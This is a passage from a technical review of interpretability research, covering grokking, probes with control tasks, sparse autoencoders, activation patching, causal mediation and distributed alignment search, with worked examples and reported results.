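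For a quantitative test, Sheppard and colleagues trained a small two-layer transformer on division modulo 97. Given x and y, the transformer must find the number z from 0 to 96 for which y times z leaves the same remainder as x when divided by 97. It trained on half of the 9,312 possible problems. Networks on this task typically show grokking, meaning they fit the training problems early and generalise to the others much later. In one run without the penalty, the transformer fitted the training half in under 1,000 steps but needed about 79,000 to solve the rest.

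The researchers recorded how many training steps it took for accuracy on the unseen problems to first reach 99 per cent. The table shows the median over eight seeds for the runs that also used weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. Runs were limited to 150,000 steps. With weight decay alone, the median was 98,000 steps.

| Activity the autoencoder compresses | Updated on the best-reconstructed activity | Random and never updated | Updated on all activity |
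|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron across problems | 48,000 | 92,000 | 79,000 |
| One attention weight across problems | 8,000 | only 1 of 8 runs succeeded | 38,000 |
| A layer's neurons on one problem | 31,000 | 41,000 | 59,000 |
| A layer's attention weights on one problem | 13,000 | 33,000 | 41,000 |

The best variant needed about 12 times fewer steps than weight decay alone, and the other three needed about 2 to 8 times fewer. Each step takes more computation, however, because the autoencoder needs training too. When the method compressed a whole layer's activity, even a random autoencoder, used as a control, more than halved the number of steps. Some of the gain in that case must therefore come from squeezing activity through a narrow layer, not from anything the autoencoder learned about regularity.

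This experiment shows that the added penalty changes how soon the transformer generalises. The butterfly result shows that gradient descent can reach more regular maps without evolution or human selection. But an intervention can work without reversing the original cause, so neither result shows that ordinary training produces fractured representations because it lacks such a penalty, or that the evolved networks are orderly because something rewarded compressibility.

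In the transformer experiment, Sheppard and colleagues also did not measure whether the penalty separated any factors, so the speed-up could have come about in another way. All eight runs with weight decay alone eventually generalised, and the researchers show that highly regular activity emerged gradually in one of them. In this task, the penalty's clearest effect is on timing. They also cite Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) for the suggestion that network representations may be easier to understand than researchers thought. If so, there would be less disorder to explain.

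### Why outputs leave the representation open

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out exactly how much the internal representations of a simple network can vary while its outputs stay the same. The network has two layers and no nonlinear functions, so its output is W₂W₁x, where x is the input, W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices, and W₁x is the hidden representation. They assume a convex, differentiable loss, such as the mean squared error, and a hidden layer at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output. Under these conditions, every local minimum of the loss is global. Their description of the solutions holds for any training data and any learning algorithm.

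For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden representation but not the output, and this accounts for much of the freedom. Suppose the network receives size s and position p and has to output both. Its hidden code can be (s, p), which is axis-aligned; (s + p, s − p), which is factored; or (s + p, p), which is only linearly decodable. The second layer passes the first code on unchanged and undoes the mixing in the other two, so the outputs are identical for every input.

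A hidden layer with more units than the task needs allows even more varied representations, because it can carry inputs that are irrelevant to the task as long as the second layer cancels them. To illustrate this, Braun and colleagues chose a solution to a classification task in which the hidden activities, plotted as points, form the outline of an elephant.

Most of this freedom disappears if the solution must also minimise certain measures of weight size or hidden activity. Braun and colleagues consider solutions that minimise the sum of the squared weights in both layers, and solutions that minimise the squared hidden activity plus the squared weights of the second layer. In both cases, the training data determine the hidden representation up to a rotation or reflection. If size and position are independent and vary equally, the hidden code in the example must be a rotated and perhaps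 rescaled copy of (s, p), so it is always factored but axis-aligned only by chance. Minimising the size of the product W₂W₁ does not constrain the hidden representation in this way, because the product is the same for every Q.

The same reasoning shows which pressures could favour an economical solution. Performance on new data depends only on W₂W₁, so it cannot. Neither can robustness to noise in the inputs. Noise in the weights is different. An error in W₂ does more damage when hidden activity is large, and an error in W₁ does more damage when W₂ is large. For suitably scaled noise, the solutions that suffer least are exactly those that minimise

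‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²,

where X contains all the training inputs and the bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries.

This suggests another possible reason the Picbreeder networks are orderly. Mutation is a form of noise in the weights, and a lineage survived only if people still liked its pictures after many mutations. But the theorem covers only linear networks, and the Picbreeder networks are strongly nonlinear.

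Braun and colleagues found similar freedom in a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden neurons that classified handwritten digits. They reshaped its hidden activity on 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants while keeping every predicted label on the training set. They also changed networks without altering the output at all, for example by duplicating neurons and halving their outgoing weights, or by adding neurons with no outgoing weights. Across eight initialisations, noise in the weights generally harmed these expanded networks more than the originals.

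### How training selects one of many solutions

The analysis by Braun and colleagues leaves open which solution training will reach. Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the identity*, studied this in a network that only has to output its input:

f(x) = (I + W₂)(I + W₁)x.

The identity matrices I represent connections that pass the signal on unchanged, as in a transformer's residual stream. Setting W₁ and W₂ to zero solves the task, but so does any other choice where the second layer undoes the first. The first layer can therefore rotate, stretch or shear the input. The researchers added random noise ε to each target, so that y = x + ε, and trained the network by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of examples.

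With a single input number, the layers multiply it by a = 1 + w₁ and b = 1 + w₂, and every pair with ab = 1 is a solution. In the experiments, training quickly reached the curve ab = 1 and then drifted along it to a = b = 1 or a = b = −1. The noise explains the drift. Once ab = 1, the only error left on each example is ε, and the gradients with respect to w₁ and w₂ are −2εbx and −2εax. If x and ε have variance 1, the average squared length of the gradient is

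4(a² + b²) = 4(a² + 1/a²),

which is smallest at a = 1 and a = −1. More generally, SGD behaves approximately as if it minimised the ordinary loss plus η/4 times the average squared batch gradient, where η is the step size. Where the ordinary loss is flat, the added term decides.

When inputs have many dimensions and vary equally in all of them, this added term is smallest if

(I + W₁)ᵀ(I + W₁) = Σ^(1/2),

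where Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise and ᵀ denotes the transpose. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, the first layer is a pure rotation, possibly with a reflection. Otherwise it stretches each direction by the fourth root of the noise variance there, so 16 times the variance means twice the stretch. Networks with 16 inputs closely followed this rule.

By this formula, noise in the targets can change the grade of separation. Suppose the inputs are size (s) and position (p), and the noise has 16 times as much variance along s + p as along s − p. The first layer then stretches one diagonal twice as much as the other, so the hidden directions for size and position are only about 53 degrees apart. This code is linearly decodable but not factored. It would be factored if the noise were equal in all directions, even though the best output is the input in both cases.

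Arditi and colleagues could also change one thing at a time, which was not possible in the skull comparison. Adding weight decay moved the stretching factors towards 1, but uneven noise kept them from reaching it. In another experiment they wrote each weight matrix as a product of two matrices, W = AB, which leaves the set of possible functions unchanged. Both kinds of network started from the same non-zero W₁ and W₂. Without weight decay, both matrices shrank to zero in the networks with the product form, but not in those with ordinary weights.

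Even in this setting, the theory identifies the solutions that SGD should favour but doesn't prove that SGD converges to them. Its predictions differed from the results in some experiments where the inputs and the noise varied along different axes. The theory also assumes fresh examples at every step and a constant step size, and it doesn't cover adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which Sheppard and colleagues used for the butterfly.

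This kind of drift also cannot explain the trained skull network. Kumar and colleagues used every pixel at every step and exact target colours, so the gradient vanishes as the picture becomes perfect, and the added term vanishes with it. Nothing then moves the network from one perfect solution to another, so its representation depends on where training started and the path it took.

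## Finding where factors are encoded: probes and sparse autoencoders

Networks with identical outputs can differ inside, so testing a claim about a hidden layer requires measuring that layer. Researchers usually start with a probe, a small model trained to predict a factor from the layer's activity. If a probe can read an object's size from one layer but not from the previous one, the network has made size easier to read between the two. Training a probe requires labels for the factor, and nobody has a full list of the factors a language model represents. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for candidate factors without labels.

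### How to probe a layer

For two factors such as size and position, the procedure is:

1. Choose layers at several depths, including the input, to see where each factor becomes easier to read.
2. Build inputs in which the factors vary independently. If large shapes appear mostly on the left, a probe for size can succeed by reading position.
3. Set aside some combinations, such as small shapes near the right edge, and fit one linear probe per factor on the rest.
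4. Test the probes on the combinations set aside. A probe that has memorised combinations is likely to fail here.
5. Find the direction in which each factor moves the activity. For size, average the activity over all inputs with a large shape, do the same for small shapes, and subtract. Then measure the angles between the directions for different factors.

Step 5 uses averages because a probe's weights can point in a different direction from the one in which the factor moves the activity. For example, if a network encodes size s and position p as (s + p, p), changing the size moves the activity along (1, 0), but the probe for size has weights (1, −1).

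Success in step 4 supports only the claim that the factors are linearly decodable. Right angles in step 5 are evidence for a factored representation. Showing axis alignment requires looking at single neurons.

A representation can have right angles between its averages and still fall short of the middle grade. Suppose three neurons carry size s, position p and their product s·p, and both factors vary independently and evenly between −1 and 1. The product averages to zero at every size and at every position, so step 5 gives the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). These are at right angles, even though the third neuron mixes the factors. A further check is to approximate each activity vector as the sum of a part that depends only on size and a part that depends only on position, and measure how much of the variance these sums explain. Here they explain 86 per cent, and the rest comes from the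 mixing.

In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) ran tests of this kind on widely used image models, including CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, and DINO, which learns from pictures alone. On dSprites and two other data sets, they fitted one linear probe per factor on 10 per cent of the combinations and tested it on another 10 per cent.

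Sums of single-factor parts accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance in the trained models, compared with 12 to 42 per cent in a network with random weights. The cosine between directions for different factors (0 if they are at right angles) averaged 0.09 to 0.12 in the trained models and 0.32 in the random one. The trained models are therefore partly factored. Uselis and colleagues computed the variance shares only within the directions the probes use, so mixing elsewhere in the layer did not lower them. Models with higher shares also classified unseen combinations more accurately.

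### Linear probes, control labels and untrained networks

A linear probe suits these questions because the weakest grade is defined by what a weighted sum can recover. A nonlinear probe, such as a small MLP, can test whether a layer holds the information in any form. For example, it could read size from a code that stores it as distance from the origin. But a flexible probe may also do much of the computation itself, so its success is weaker evidence about the layer.

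To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compared each probe's accuracy on real labels with its accuracy on random ones. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for each word's part of speech, using 45 possible tags. In the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity.

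| Probe | Real tags (% correct) | Random tags (% correct) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP was almost no better than the linear probe on real tags, but much better at memorising random ones. On the harder task of finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, an MLP was 92.3 per cent accurate, compared with 89.0 per cent for the simpler probe. Using only linear probes can therefore miss information that is present.

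An untrained network is a second baseline, because random layers preserve much of their input. Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's word embeddings through an untrained recurrent network and got 96.3 per cent accuracy with a linear probe, compared with 96.6 per cent for ELMo's second trained layer. Accuracy barely differed, but selectivity was 31.4 for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained network, which suggests that probes on the trained layer relied less on recognising individual words.

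Some papers criticize control tasks. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that probes were substantially less accurate on random tags when they read a random model instead of a trained one. Accuracy on the control task therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe, and the paper uses this to question selectivity as a measure of the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb but always has the same tag in the control task, so the control is purely a memory exercise and doesn't resemble the real task.

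It helps to design the control around a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict success or failure from a language model's hidden states. Success rates differ between positions in the sequence, so a probe could score well by inferring the position. One control shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves each position's success rate but breaks the link between labels and individual states. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

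### A factor that can be read but is not used

Even a perfect probe with good controls can find a factor that the network ignores. Suppose a network has to say whether a shape is large, and we test it on 1,000 pictures, half of them with large shapes. Two units in one layer, a and b, are both 1 for large shapes and 0 for small ones. The next layer computes

2a + 0b − 1

and the network answers "large" when the result is positive.

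A probe on a alone and a probe on b alone are each right on all 1,000 pictures, so probing cannot distinguish the two units. Setting b to 0 changes no output, because its weight in the next layer is zero. But setting a to 0 makes the result −1 for every picture, so the network calls all of them small and its accuracy falls from 100 to 50 per cent.

Tests with held-out combinations and random labels would not reveal the problem, because b does encode size. A probe with access to both units can also mislead. If its training penalises large weights, it weights a and b equally, so half of what it reads has no effect on the network. Such unused information is likely in a transformer, because what one layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it, even if nothing reads it any more.

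### Factors that variance hides

The opposite mistake is to overlook a factor because it accounts for little of the network's activity, even though the network uses it. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two independent features of 32 inputs, each either zero or one. The easy feature was the value of one input. The hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. Each feature had its own output, so both mattered equally for the task, and the networks learned both perfectly.

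However, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) found in *Representation biases* that the easy feature explained over 50 per cent of the variance in the layer just before the output, while the hard one explained only about 5 per cent. A plot of the two largest principal components showed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and no visible trace of the hard one. When the researchers kept only those two components, the network still got the easy feature right every time, but it needed at least four to do better than chance on the hard one.

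Changing the network's activity confirmed that it used both features. Each change added or subtracted a multiple of the difference between the activity patterns for a feature's two values. This flipped every answer about that feature without affecting answers about the other feature, unless the change was very large. The hard feature took a smaller change to flip, as expected from its smaller variance.

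Two causes explain most of the gap. One is that networks learn the easy feature first, and teaching them the hard one first narrowed the gap. The other is that networks can compute the hard feature in more ways, which spreads its variance over different patterns. When Lampinen and colleagues taught the hard feature first and counted every pattern of its four inputs, the gap disappeared. Features present in 10 per cent of the examples also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in half.

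The bias is common but does not always favour the simple feature. Residual networks trained on pictures of single objects represented shape most strongly, although colour was easier to learn, so there is no fixed correction. The bias also affects comparisons between networks. Networks trained on the same hard features could look less like each other than like networks trained only on easy ones. A training intervention could therefore seem to change a representation greatly, or hardly at all, because of which features dominate its variance.

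Variance also doesn't show what training added. A linear probe decoded the easy feature from an untrained network with at least 98 per cent accuracy.

### Superposition

Single neurons can look mixed even when a network keeps its features in separate directions. This happens under superposition, when a layer stores more features than it has neurons. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the idea as

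x = Σⱼ aⱼfⱼ,

where x is the layer's activity, each fⱼ is the direction of one feature, and most of the strengths aⱼ are zero for any given input.

A layer of two neurons can represent three features, A, B and C, along directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron responds to all three features, and the second responds to B and C. The code would look entangled to anyone who examined one neuron at a time.

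We can detect A by measuring the activity along its direction and checking whether it exceeds 0.25. If each feature is either absent or present at strength 1, this activity is at least 0.5 when A is present, alone or with one other feature, and at most 0 when A is absent. Superposition works when few features are active at once. In this example, detection fails only when all three are present, because their directions cancel out and the activity is zero, as if none were there.

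A code that represents three features as directions in a plane is not factored, because the three directions cannot all be at right angles. But measurements on single neurons understate how separate the features are. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that neurons shared between concepts also complicate causal tests, because changing one neuron disturbs every concept it helps encode. A probe can find the right direction when labels are available, but without labels researchers need another way to choose among all possible directions.

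### How a sparse autoencoder is trained

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activity in terms of a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Researchers first run the original network on many inputs and record the activity x. In the basic version, as Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) describe it in *SAEBench*, the autoencoder then computes

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E),  x̂ = W_D h + b_D.

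ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of h is a latent, and the matching column of W_D is its direction in the original layer. Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to minimise

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is λ times the sum of the latents' activities, and it favours descriptions that use few latents. The columns of W_D have a fixed length, since otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking h and lengthening the columns. Some newer versions replace the penalty with a rule such as TopK, which keeps only a set number of the most active latents for each input.

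In the example with three features, the penalty is lower when latents point in the right directions. Describing B along the two neurons' axes takes activities of 0.5 and 0.87, which add up to 1.37, while a latent that points along B can describe it with an activity of 1.

The dictionaries are large. For one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders with 73,728 latents, 32 for every dimension of the layer, on 500 million tokens of text. To interpret a latent, researchers look at the inputs that activate it most, or have a language model describe them. This can reveal factors nobody thought to label. Early work on small transformers, for example, found latents for DNA sequences and legal terms.

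The same penalty can produce the wrong directions. Every pig is a mammal, so a network might represent a pig as the sum of a "mammal" direction and a "pig" direction. Suppose these directions are at right angles and each has length 1. If each has its own latent, both latents have an activity of 1 and the penalty is 2λ. A single latent that points along the sum reconstructs the pig equally well with an activity of 1.41, so the penalty is only 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a pig latent that includes the "mammal" direction, along with a mammal latent that is inactive for pigs. Researchers call this absorption. In a different failure, called splitting, several latents share one feature.

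### Testing whether the methods separate known factors

*RAVEL*, a test by Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), measures whether a method can change one fact in a language model without changing others. Suppose a method identifies part of the model's activity as encoding a city's continent. The researchers give the model a prompt about Paris and replace that part with the corresponding part from a prompt about Tokyo. The model should now place Paris in Asia but still answer that its people speak French. The score averages how often the target attribute changes and how often the others stay the same.

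For Llama2-7B, a language model from Meta, the scores were as follows. Each figure comes from the best layer for that method.

| How the method chooses what to replace | New entities (%) | New prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Replace all activity at the chosen position | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Linear probe with adversarial training | 48.8 | 50.9 |
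| Subspace trained to change the target | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Subspace trained to change the target and preserve the rest | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Principal components did no better than replacing everything, as expected if variance is a poor guide. The probe and the sparse autoencoder did better, but fell short of the methods trained directly on such replacements. Part of the autoencoder's shortfall may come from the linear classifier that Huang and colleagues used to select its latents, and from any reconstruction error, which also affects the model.

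A low score can mean that the method failed or that the model itself does not separate the attributes. None of the five supervised methods could separate country from language or latitude from longitude, which makes it more likely that the model itself does not separate those pairs. Language and continent could be separated. Separation of a city's country from its other attributes also improved with depth, as the share of other attributes left intact rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

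*SAEBench* evaluates more than 200 sparse autoencoders of seven types. Larger dictionaries generally reconstructed activity better and had latents that were easier to describe, but for most types they were worse at isolating concepts. One test takes a classifier that confuses profession with gender and deletes the 20 latents most related to gender. This usually removed less of the confusion when the dictionary was larger. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that splitting spreads the concept over more latents in larger dictionaries. The Matryoshka type, which nests small dictionaries inside larger ones and so learns broad and narrow features together, was the exception. It generally improved with size on this test in Gemma-2-2B, though its advantage did not appear in a smaller model.

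The true features of real language models are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial activity made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each autoencoder the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43 per cent of the features and the other three only 7 to 9 per cent. The recovered features were almost exclusively the most common ones. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent and the other three almost none.

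On real language-model activity, the same researchers compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which they held some parts at or near random values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for the fully trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 when probing with a few latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 on edits like those in *RAVEL*. Good scores on these tests therefore do not show that training found the model's own features.

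Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, looked for the merging that the pig example predicts. The data had 256 known features in 64 dimensions, and in some versions one feature of a pair appeared only together with the other. None of 200 training runs recovered all the features, and none produced a latent that met the definition of a merged pair. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity almost perfectly, but on average they activated about 12 to 28 times as many latents as there were active features, and most latents pointed well away from any true feature. Splitting occurred only when there were twice as many latents as features, in 5 of 20 runs. Training for twice as long did not help in the one setting where Plascencia tried it.

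These runs used the basic design and had more features active for the layer's size than many earlier artificial tests, so they do not rule out merging elsewhere. But they show that training may not reach the solution with the lowest loss. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) also found that a more flexible type of autoencoder reconstructed well by exploiting the overlap between features, without learning the features themselves. Better training can reduce some of the known failures. *C²R* (2026) adds a penalty for inconsistency across samples and reports less absorption in models of up to 8 billion parameters.

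A linear probe is more dependable than a sparse autoencoder for finding a factor that has labels. Sparse autoencoders are more useful for suggesting factors to test, and if no latent matches a factor, that is weak evidence that the network lacks it.

### From reading a factor to explaining it

Probing can show that size and position are linearly decodable at a given layer, and measuring the angles between their directions can show how close they are to being factored. Lampinen and colleagues also require that changing a pattern of activity alters behaviour in the expected way before they count it as a representation. Testing this requires intervening on the network, for example by setting unit b to 0.

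Finding what causes the separation requires a different kind of experiment. Comparing the trained image models with the untrained one suggests that training made the directions more orthogonal, but it does not show whether the data, the objective or the optimiser caused this. In the experiments with easy and hard features, the effect of learning order became clear only when the researchers changed the order and retrained the networks.

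## Tracing how factors are separated: patching and circuit analysis

If probes show that two factors are mixed in one layer and separate in the next, some computation between the two layers separates them. To find that computation, researchers change part of the network's activity during a run and measure which factors change in the output.

### Patching a network that separates two factors

Let a and b be two factors that vary independently. A small network receives them in mixed form, as

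x₁ = a + b,  x₂ = a − b,

and computes two hidden units,

h₁ = x₁ + x₂,  h₂ = x₁ − x₂.

Its last layer outputs h₁/2 as the value of a and h₂/2 as the value of b. Activation patching takes three runs:

1. Run the network on a base input. With a = 1 and b = 2, the inputs are (3, −1) and the hidden units are (2, 4).
2. Run it on a source input and record the activity. With a = 3 and b = 5, the inputs are (8, −2) and the hidden units are (6, 10).
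3. Run it on the base input again, but replace one unit's activity with its value from the source run, and let the later layers compute as usual.

Replacing h₁ makes the hidden units (6, 4), so the network outputs a = 3 and b = 2, and only a has changed. Replacing x₁ makes the inputs (8, −1) and the hidden units (7, 9), so the network outputs a = 3.5 and b = 4.5. Both factors have changed, and neither has its base or source value.

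The separation therefore happens between the input and the hidden layer. Given the weights, factor b reaches h₁ as +b through x₁ and as −b through x₂, and the two contributions cancel. We can test this explanation by cutting the connection from x₂ to h₁. That leaves h₁ = a + b, and on the base input the network outputs 1.5 for a instead of 1.

The hidden layer adds axis alignment here. The input code (a + b, a − b) is already factored, as a patch along a direction can show. Replacing only the part of the base input that lies along (1, 1) changes the inputs to (5, 1), and the network again outputs a = 3 and b = 2.

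Researchers also patch in zeros or a component's average activity instead of activity from another input, as Cirillo and colleagues describe. Zeros and averages can show that the network needs a component, but only activity from another input can show which value of a factor the component carries. To test for separation, researchers also have to measure the factor that should stay the same. When Cirillo and colleagues patched an audio classifier, replacing the activity of any one of its first three MLPs changed the answer from "rain" to "vacuum cleaner". This shows that these MLPs carry the class of sound, but not whether they also carry other factors, such as loudness.

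Patching every component of a large model takes one run per component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. For each component, it multiplies the difference between the source and base activity by the gradient of the output with respect to the component's activity. The estimate is exact for a linear network like the one above and approximate for nonlinear ones.

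### How much of an effect one component carries

Causal mediation analysis divides an effect among the routes that produce it. For example, a drug may affect a patient directly and indirectly, by changing the patient's use of aspirin. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) applied this idea to language models by treating neurons and other components as mediators between the input and the output.

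In the two-factor network, changing the input from base to source raises a by 2 and b by 3. These are the total effects. Patching one unit at a time gives each unit's share of them:

| Patched unit | Share of the change in a | Share of the change in b |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 125% | 83% |
| x₂ | −25% | 17% |
| h₁ | 100% | 0% |
| h₂ | 0% | 100% |

The shares within each layer add up to 100 per cent because the network is linear. In a nonlinear network, a component's effect can depend on the activity of the others, and its share then depends on how the researcher measures it.

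Let Y(i, j) be the network's output on input i when one component's activity is set to its value on input j, where 0 is the base input and 1 is the source input. The total effect of changing the input from base to source is Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0). A researcher can patch the component's source activity into the base run, which has the effect Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0), or patch its base activity into the source run, which removes the effect Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0). *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) calls the effect added to the base run the pure indirect effect and the effect removed from the source run the natural indirect effect. The natural indirect effect minus the pure indirect effect is the interaction between the component and the rest of the network.

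Suppose two units are each 1 for large shapes and 0 for small ones, and the output is the larger of the two. Inserting one unit's activity from a large-shape source run into a small-shape run raises the output from 0 to 1, but removing that activity from the source run changes nothing, because the other unit keeps the output at 1. The interaction between the units is −1. If the output is instead the product of the two units, inserting one has no effect and removing one has the full effect. A researcher who patches in only one direction will therefore miss both units in one of these networks.

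Backup components also occur in GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads. Researchers often test it on sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads, including "name movers" that copy the right name. Vaidyanathan and colleagues later measured how much each head contributed to the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names. For one name mover, the pure indirect effect was 2.58 but the natural indirect effect was only 0.29.

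Wang and colleagues had found the backup heads by disabling groups of heads together. Disabling the name movers raised the natural indirect effect of one backup head from 0.05 to 0.31. Three other heads that they had labelled as backups had about the same effect with or without the name movers, so they did not simply take over when the name movers were disabled. Disabling all 144 heads did less damage than disabling only the 26 in the circuit, because without the circuit the remaining heads pushed the model towards the wrong name.

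Patching in both directions reveals many of these cases, and disabling suspected backups in groups reveals more, although a large model has too many possible groups to test them all. Using inputs that differ in only one factor also helps, because the interaction tends to shrink as the two runs become more alike. When the two inputs differed only in whether a noun was singular or plural, the two measures gave almost the same ranking of GPT-2's heads, with a correlation of 0.996. In the task with Mary and John, the correlation was 0.51 when the base sentence used three unrelated names.

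Patching can also miss components when the inputs are very similar. If the base sentence only swaps the two names, it still contains a repeated name, so patching the heads that detect repetition changes little. In this setup, none of the circuit's four induction heads ranked in the top 26 by natural indirect effect.

### Patching a learned subspace

In larger networks the factors rarely line up with single neurons, so researchers have to find the right directions before they can patch along them. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) for this purpose. Its patches are called interchange interventions, and the search works as follows:

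1. Write down a simple algorithm that solves the network's task, with the factors as intermediate variables.
2. Choose a layer, rotate its activity with an orthogonal matrix, and assign a separate group of the rotated coordinates to each variable.
3. Run the network on a base input, replace one variable's coordinates with those from a source input, rotate back, and let the later layers continue.
4. Compare the output with the algorithm's output when the same variable takes its source value.
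5. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent until the two agree as often as possible. The network's own weights stay fixed.

The score is the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patches after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. The groups of coordinates are orthogonal, so a high score for two variables is evidence that the network has a factored representation of them and uses it.

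Geiger and colleagues trained a three-layer network to take two pairs of objects and output "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The natural algorithm first computes two variables, one for whether each pair matches. In layer 1, DAS found separate subspaces for these variables with an accuracy of 1.00, whereas the best search over groups of neurons reached 0.60. DAS's accuracy fell to 0.57 in layer 2 and to 0.50, which is chance, in layer 3. The first layer therefore separates the two variables, but a rotation can no longer separate them once the network has begun to combine them into one answer.

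Separation appeared later in BERT, a 12-layer language model. Geiger and colleagues used a version trained to decide whether one sentence implies another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". A "not" in both sentences reverses the answer, so the two variables are whether the sentences are negated and whether the first word implies the second. They patched activity at the token BERT uses for its final decision. Accuracy was 0.67 in layer 7, 1.00 in layer 9 and 0.86 in layer 11, so the two variables became fully separable at this token between layers 7 and 9.

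In a further test, Geiger and colleagues split the subspace for the relation between the words into two parts, one for each word's identity, with an accuracy of up to 0.98. Layer 9 therefore separates the negation from the pair of words, but it may not represent the relation between them as a single fact. In the network for matching pairs, the same test failed with an accuracy of about 0.5, which suggests that its first layer does represent whether a pair matches. All these figures are the best of three runs on the data used to train the rotation, so they are probably somewhat optimistic.

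*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) traced separation across the layers of transformers that infer their task from the input. In one experiment, disrupting a subspace in layers 0 and 1 raised the loss on two groups of tasks, called minor and out-of-distribution, by 17 to 32 per cent. The same kind of disruption in layers 2 to 4 raised the loss on the major tasks by at least 96 per cent, and on the other two groups by at most about 1 per cent. The groups thus share computation in the early layers but use separate computation in the later ones.

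### Circuits built from sparse-autoencoder features

Subspace patching shows where factors are separate, but not which connections carry them from layer to layer. Those connections are part of a circuit, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines as a small network of internal variables whose values are sufficient, "under specified interventions", to reproduce a behaviour. The choice of intervention matters because a set of components can be sufficient when the others are held at their average activity, but not when the others are set to zero.

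DAS also requires researchers to name the factors in advance. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) avoid this by using the latents of sparse autoencoders as the parts of the circuit. Each latent is a node, and so is the part of the activity that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. They take pairs of inputs that differ in one respect, such as "the teacher" and "the teachers", and measure how much more likely the model is to output "are" than "is". They estimate each node's effect on this difference by attribution patching or a more accurate variant that averages the gradient over ten points between the two inputs. They keep the nodes whose effect exceeds a threshold, and select the connections between them in the same way.

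To test a circuit C, they set every node outside it to its average activity and compute its faithfulness,

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m is the average preference for the right verb, M is the full model and ∅ is the model with every node at its average. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the full model. They also remove the circuit and run the rest. If the rest still performs well, the circuit has missed something, such as a backup.

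In Pythia-70M, a small language model, a circuit of about 100 latents and remainders explained most of the model's performance, whereas a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 to explain half. The comparison is biased towards the latents, because each remainder, the part of an activation that the latents fail to reconstruct, counts as one node but can contain as much information as many neurons. Removing the remainders in the residual stream severely reduced the circuit's performance.

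Marks and colleagues traced a circuit for sentences like "The girls that the teacher sees have", where the model has to keep track of a plural subject while it processes a clause with a singular noun. In both Pythia-70M and the larger Gemma-2-2B, some latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and others detect where the clause begins and ends. The number latents directly promote matching verbs. The clause-boundary latents also help move the subject's number to the end of the clause, where latents that favour particular verb forms use it. The model therefore first represents grammatical number and sentence structure in separate latents, then combines them when it predicts the verb.

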